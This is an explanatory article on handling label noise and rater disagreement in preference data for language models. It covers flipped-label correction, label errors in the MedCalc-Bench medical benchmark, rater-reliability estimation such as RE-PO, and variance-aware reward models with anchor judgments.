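Xu and colleagues' method uses the lengths of the answers in each pair to estimate the probability that the pair's label was flipped. It kept accuracy at 98.8% on HH_Golden even with 40% of labels flipped. The test favoured the method because the researchers had generated the flips with the same type of formula. When the method estimates that a label is more likely wrong than right, it trains the model towards the opposite choice. This worked for artificial flips, but if raters really did prefer short answers for some kinds of question, the method might treat their preference as an error and reverse it.

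Wu also flipped the labels of particular pairs. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed what the models learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest leads did much less damage. The formula suggests the opposite, because reversing a close pair changes the expected share of labels only from, for example, 0.55 to 0.45, while reversing a clear one changes it from 0.95 to 0.05. Until others repeat the experiment, it is safer to conclude only that it matters which pairs are mislabeled, not that errors on close pairs are the most harmful.

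### Wrong answers in a medical benchmark

Researchers chose the errors in those experiments, but MedCalc-Bench contains unplanned ones. Its questions are medical calculations, so most have answers that can be checked. For each question, a language model reads a patient's case and calculates one of 55 scores or measurements, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness. To produce the benchmark's labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each case and scripts calculated the result.

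Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five runs of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate all 1,047 test answers without seeing the original labels. The runs agreed well enough to give a new label in 887 cases. In 220 of these, the old and new labels differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance, and in another 66 the runs found that the answer couldn't be calculated from the case. So at least 27.3% of the test cases probably had a wrong label or no valid answer. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the old one in 10, so the new labels were much better on these cases but still far from perfect.

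Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. In one case GPT-4 seems to have mistaken the patient's haemoglobin for albumin, a different blood protein. A faulty script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice and gave a score of 16 instead of 12, though the scale's maximum is 15. A script repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions arise, so a model in training can learn it.

Other cases had several defensible answers. Some described a patient over weeks without specifying whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Official guidelines also differ. To compare 100 mg of methadone a day with morphine, a doctor using an older American guideline would multiply by 12 and get 1,200 mg, while one using the current guideline would multiply by 4.7 and get 470 mg. If the question doesn't specify a guideline, a more careful calculation won't settle which answer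 is right.

To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones, and kept everything else the same. Graded against the new test labels, the copy trained on the original labels reached 62.6% accuracy and the copy trained on the new labels reached 71.4%.

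Part of this gap may come from the grading. Gemini produced both the second copy's training labels and the test labels, so that copy could do better on the test by learning Gemini's habits. It could also learn to answer that a score was impossible to calculate, which the original labels never rewarded but which was the correct response in 66 of the 887 test cases. If the first copy missed all 66 and the second got them all right, those cases would account for 7.4 of the roughly 9 points. Recognizing when a score can't be calculated is useful in a medical system, but it doesn't make the calculations more accurate.

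### Estimating each rater's reliability

If some raters make more mistakes than others, a developer can give their labels less weight. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each rater's reliability while training the language model. They define reliability as the chance that a rater's label matches the true preference. The method works like this:

1. Give every rater the same starting reliability, such as 0.9.
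2. For each label, take the rater's reliability *η* and the model's current probability *p* that the chosen answer is better. Combine them into a probability *w* that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

3. Train the model on the recorded label with weight *w* and on the opposite label with weight 1 − *w*.
4. Set each rater's reliability to the average *w* of their labels, then go back to step 2.

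Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 20% chance of being better. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the label still has a 69% chance of being correct. If the reliability is 0.6, that chance is 27%, and the model trains mostly on the opposite label.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. The method raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge. When they added artificial noise to another dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. They warn that the method could fail if the starting model judges answers badly, because it would then treat the wrong labels as reliable.

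This approach suits label noise, especially when a few careless raters cause most of it. It is much less suitable for systematic disagreement, because it assumes that every pair has one true preference. Suppose the two groups from the drug-dose example make up 70% and 30% of the raters and disagree in the same way on every pair. The larger group's labels push the model towards cautious replies, so the method treats more of the smaller group's labels as errors and lowers its estimate of that group's reliability. Once the estimate falls below one half, the method counts the smaller group's labels as evidence for the opposite choice. The model can end up favouring caution at least as strongly as the larger group does, although almost a third of the raters disagree. If the groups disagreed on only a few topics, the effect would be weaker, but the method would still judge raters by their agreement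 with the majority.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues also estimate reliability, infer a true label, and give more weight to pairs on which raters agree. This limits the damage from careless labels and close calls, but it also means the model learns least from the questions on which people's standards differ most.

### Predicting a spread of scores

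A developer can instead train the reward model to predict the disagreement. The simplest way is to replace the majority's choice with the share of votes, such as 0.7 when seven out of ten raters choose answer A. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model still turns every such split into the same small difference in reward, whatever caused the disagreement.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, predict two numbers for each answer, an average score *r* and a spread *s*. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is

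$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A 70% preference could come from a gap of 0.52 between the averages and a combined spread of 1, or from a gap of 2.1 and a combined spread of 4. Multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the size of either.

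To fix it, Fang and colleagues add two coarse judgments, which they call anchors, of whether each answer on its own clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. An answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1. An answer with chances of 69% and 50% also has an average of 1, but its spread is 2, so opinions of it vary more.

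The anchors improved accuracy, though not always by much. When trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, an ordinary reward model scored 79.4% on RewardBench, while models trained with anchors scored between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on the source of the anchors. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose from 60.9% to between 61.4% and 63.0%. However, because the anchors came from other AI models rather than people, some of the gain may come from information those models added about what makes a good answer, and the predicted spread may not match how much people disagree.

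Developers can use the spread to avoid divisive answers. If they score each answer as its average minus one spread, the first answer in the example gets 0 and the second gets −1. When Fang and colleagues chose answers using scores of this kind, a separate reward model rated the results more highly.

Ambiguity, systematic disagreement and careless clicking can all widen a predicted spread, so the spread can't show which one caused a split vote. It also describes opinion as a single hump around the average, which fits the drug-dose example badly because each group has a clear view and hardly anyone is in the middle. If the developer knows which raters belong to which group, a separate score for each group would recover both the 90% and the 10%. Someone would still have to decide which score to use when a new user asks about a dose.
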